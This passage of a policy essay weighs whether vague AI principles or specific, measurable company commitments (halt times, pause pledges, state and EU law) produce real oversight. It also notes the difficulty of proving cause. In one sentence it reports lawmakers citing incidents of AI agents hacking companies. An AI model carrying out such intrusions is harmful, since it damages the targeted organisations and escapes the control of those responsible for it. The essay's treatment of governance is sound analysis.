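A low score for the Dumfries text is fair, but it isn't necessarily a criticism. The Ditchley Foundation says it didn't aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles as values and limits for judging choices. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and then listed what engineers would have to add, including who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and how people can intervene when something goes wrong.

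Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both efforts. Within two days they had accepted dates for one set of promises and been associated with another that had none, which would be surprising if general language simply drove out specific language. The British government also didn't treat the principles as a reason to wait. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the launch, had called for global action on AI a few days earlier, and Thesis9 reports that he wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to push for international "guardrails". But a few days is too short a time to rule out delay, and a government can ask for action abroad while doing little at home.

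### Promises with numbers in them

Companies can be much more precise when they choose to be. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could test this in an afternoon by giving the order and timing the response. The sentence scores three on the five-part test, with one point each for the actor, the action and the quantity.

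The 35 seconds cover only the last step, which begins when someone gives the order. They don't include the time staff take to notice a problem and decide to act, which could be hours. The figure can be checked, but not by readers outside the company, who can't run the test. It becomes better evidence for the public only once someone independent has checked it.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is also specific enough to be met, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met it. A statement such as "We take the acceleration of AI research seriously" could never have led to such an announcement, because it sets no threshold. Anthropic's threshold leaves more to judgement than OpenAI's number of seconds, however, because it depends on expectations of future models, and two honest people could form different expectations from the same data.

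Companies also revise specific commitments, and sometimes break them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Although stating a figure didn't ensure that the team got the computing power, it gave reporters a specific promise to ask about.

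Revisions to frontier safety frameworks have tended to loosen the strictest terms. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause letting it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that framework with one without an unconditional promise to pause, arguing that a pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

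These changes complicate the case for specific wording as the solution. A promise to pause matters most when a company would lose the most by pausing, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite it. General promises last longer because they never require such a sacrifice, but that doesn't make them more valuable. Readers learned more about both companies from the revisions than they could have from years of unchanged statements about responsibility.

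Keeping a specific promise may change nothing if the company was already doing what it promised. OpenAI made its board's safety committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, two years before it signed the Joint Commitment. To meet the January deadline for board committees, it may need to do little more than show that it already has one.

### From principles to law

The strongest evidence that general language lays the groundwork for concrete commitments comes from Europe. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, transparency, and technical robustness. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes in Article 1. Its preamble lists the seven requirements again but describes them as non-binding.

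The binding parts come later and are much more detailed. "Human oversight", which scored almost nothing on the five-part test, became an article on high-risk systems that requires the people overseeing a system to be able to override its output or stop it. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

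The Act treats the other requirements less consistently. For environmental well-being, it mostly encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Lawmakers seem to have turned principles into firm duties only where someone could specify the duty and the cost was not too high.

It's harder to show that Europe needed the principles first. EU data protection law, adopted in 2016, already let people ask for human intervention in some automated decisions, three years before the expert group wrote about oversight. The AI Act could have started from that law. Thomas Metzinger's claim that industry kept red lines out of the guidelines gives some support to the view that the principles caused delay, since bans on some uses of AI became law only with the Act.

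California lawmakers turned voluntary frameworks into a legal duty. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers may change their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days.

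Some of the wording is easier to trace than that of most AI principles documents. In 2023 the companies promised the White House to protect "unreleased model weights", and the California law uses the same phrase when it requires them to describe how they secure those weights. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that the drafters drew on the pledges, or at least on later documents based on them. Wang and colleagues found almost no public information on this subject, so the law now requires the disclosure that the voluntary pledge failed to produce.

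The California law might also make frameworks vaguer. A developer that writes "we will pause if a model passes more than 20% of these tests" can now break the law by not pausing, whereas one that writes "we will take appropriate measures" faces much less legal risk. US securities law gives companies a similar reason to keep their ethical statements general. Researchers could test this by scoring how specific frameworks were before and after the California law took effect in January 2026, although companies have had many other reasons to rewrite them since.

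Other states followed. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they consider the three strongest state laws argued in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that recent incidents, including AI agents hacking companies, made protection more urgent. They cited the incidents, not the companies' principles, which again suggests that lawmakers respond more to incidents than to shared vocabulary.

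Companies have also asked for federal law. In June OpenAI published a proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In July the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI. OpenAI backed it, and Rubio-Licht reports that it would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In 2018 Microsoft had argued that the technology should mature before anyone wrote rules for it.

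A delay theorist would reply that asking for a law isn't the same as accepting a strict one, and that a mild federal law could override tougher state laws. This reply has some merit because Congress has already considered overriding state AI rules. The Joint Commitment can also support either view. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". But Duball describes it as a stopgap for legislation that the president continues to oppose, and the accord sets no date for deciding whether to codify anything.

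If Congress passes a law in 2027 requiring independent auditors, supporters of voluntary pledges will say the accord helped make it possible, and if no law passes, critics will say the accord reduced the pressure to legislate. Both sides could make these claims regardless of the accord's actual effect.

### Why the effect of wording is so hard to isolate

Companies tend to make specific promises about things they already intend to do. A developer that has signed a contract with an auditor will readily promise to hire one by December, but without a contract it will prefer to promise "appropriate external review". If researchers then found that companies kept their specific promises more often, the wording might not be the reason.

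Broken promises are also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and almost nobody can tell whether a company has broken a sufficiently vague promise. Most of the known failures therefore involve specific promises, such as OpenAI's failure to provide computing power it had promised. A count of broken promises would be misleading because it would make companies appear to keep nearly all their general ones.

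Other conditions also changed along with the wording. Google dropped its exclusions while competition for defence work was increasing. The Joint Commitment followed a run of hacking incidents, and the FTC's chairman was helping to lead the task force by the time it gained deadlines. In Europe, the public debate that produced the guidelines also produced support for a law. In each case at least one other cause could explain what happened, and no one can observe what Google would have done if it had kept its exclusions.

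A researcher could make some progress by comparing promises from one company that are similarly demanding but differ in precision, or by looking for drafts that show which words a committee removed and who objected to them. An experiment would be better. The White House task force could have set deadlines for two of the four layers, chosen at random for each company, and then checked whether those layers were set up sooner. Even with only six companies, that would have provided 12 layers with deadlines and 12 without. The task force set deadlines for all four, which is more sensible as policy but leaves no comparison group.
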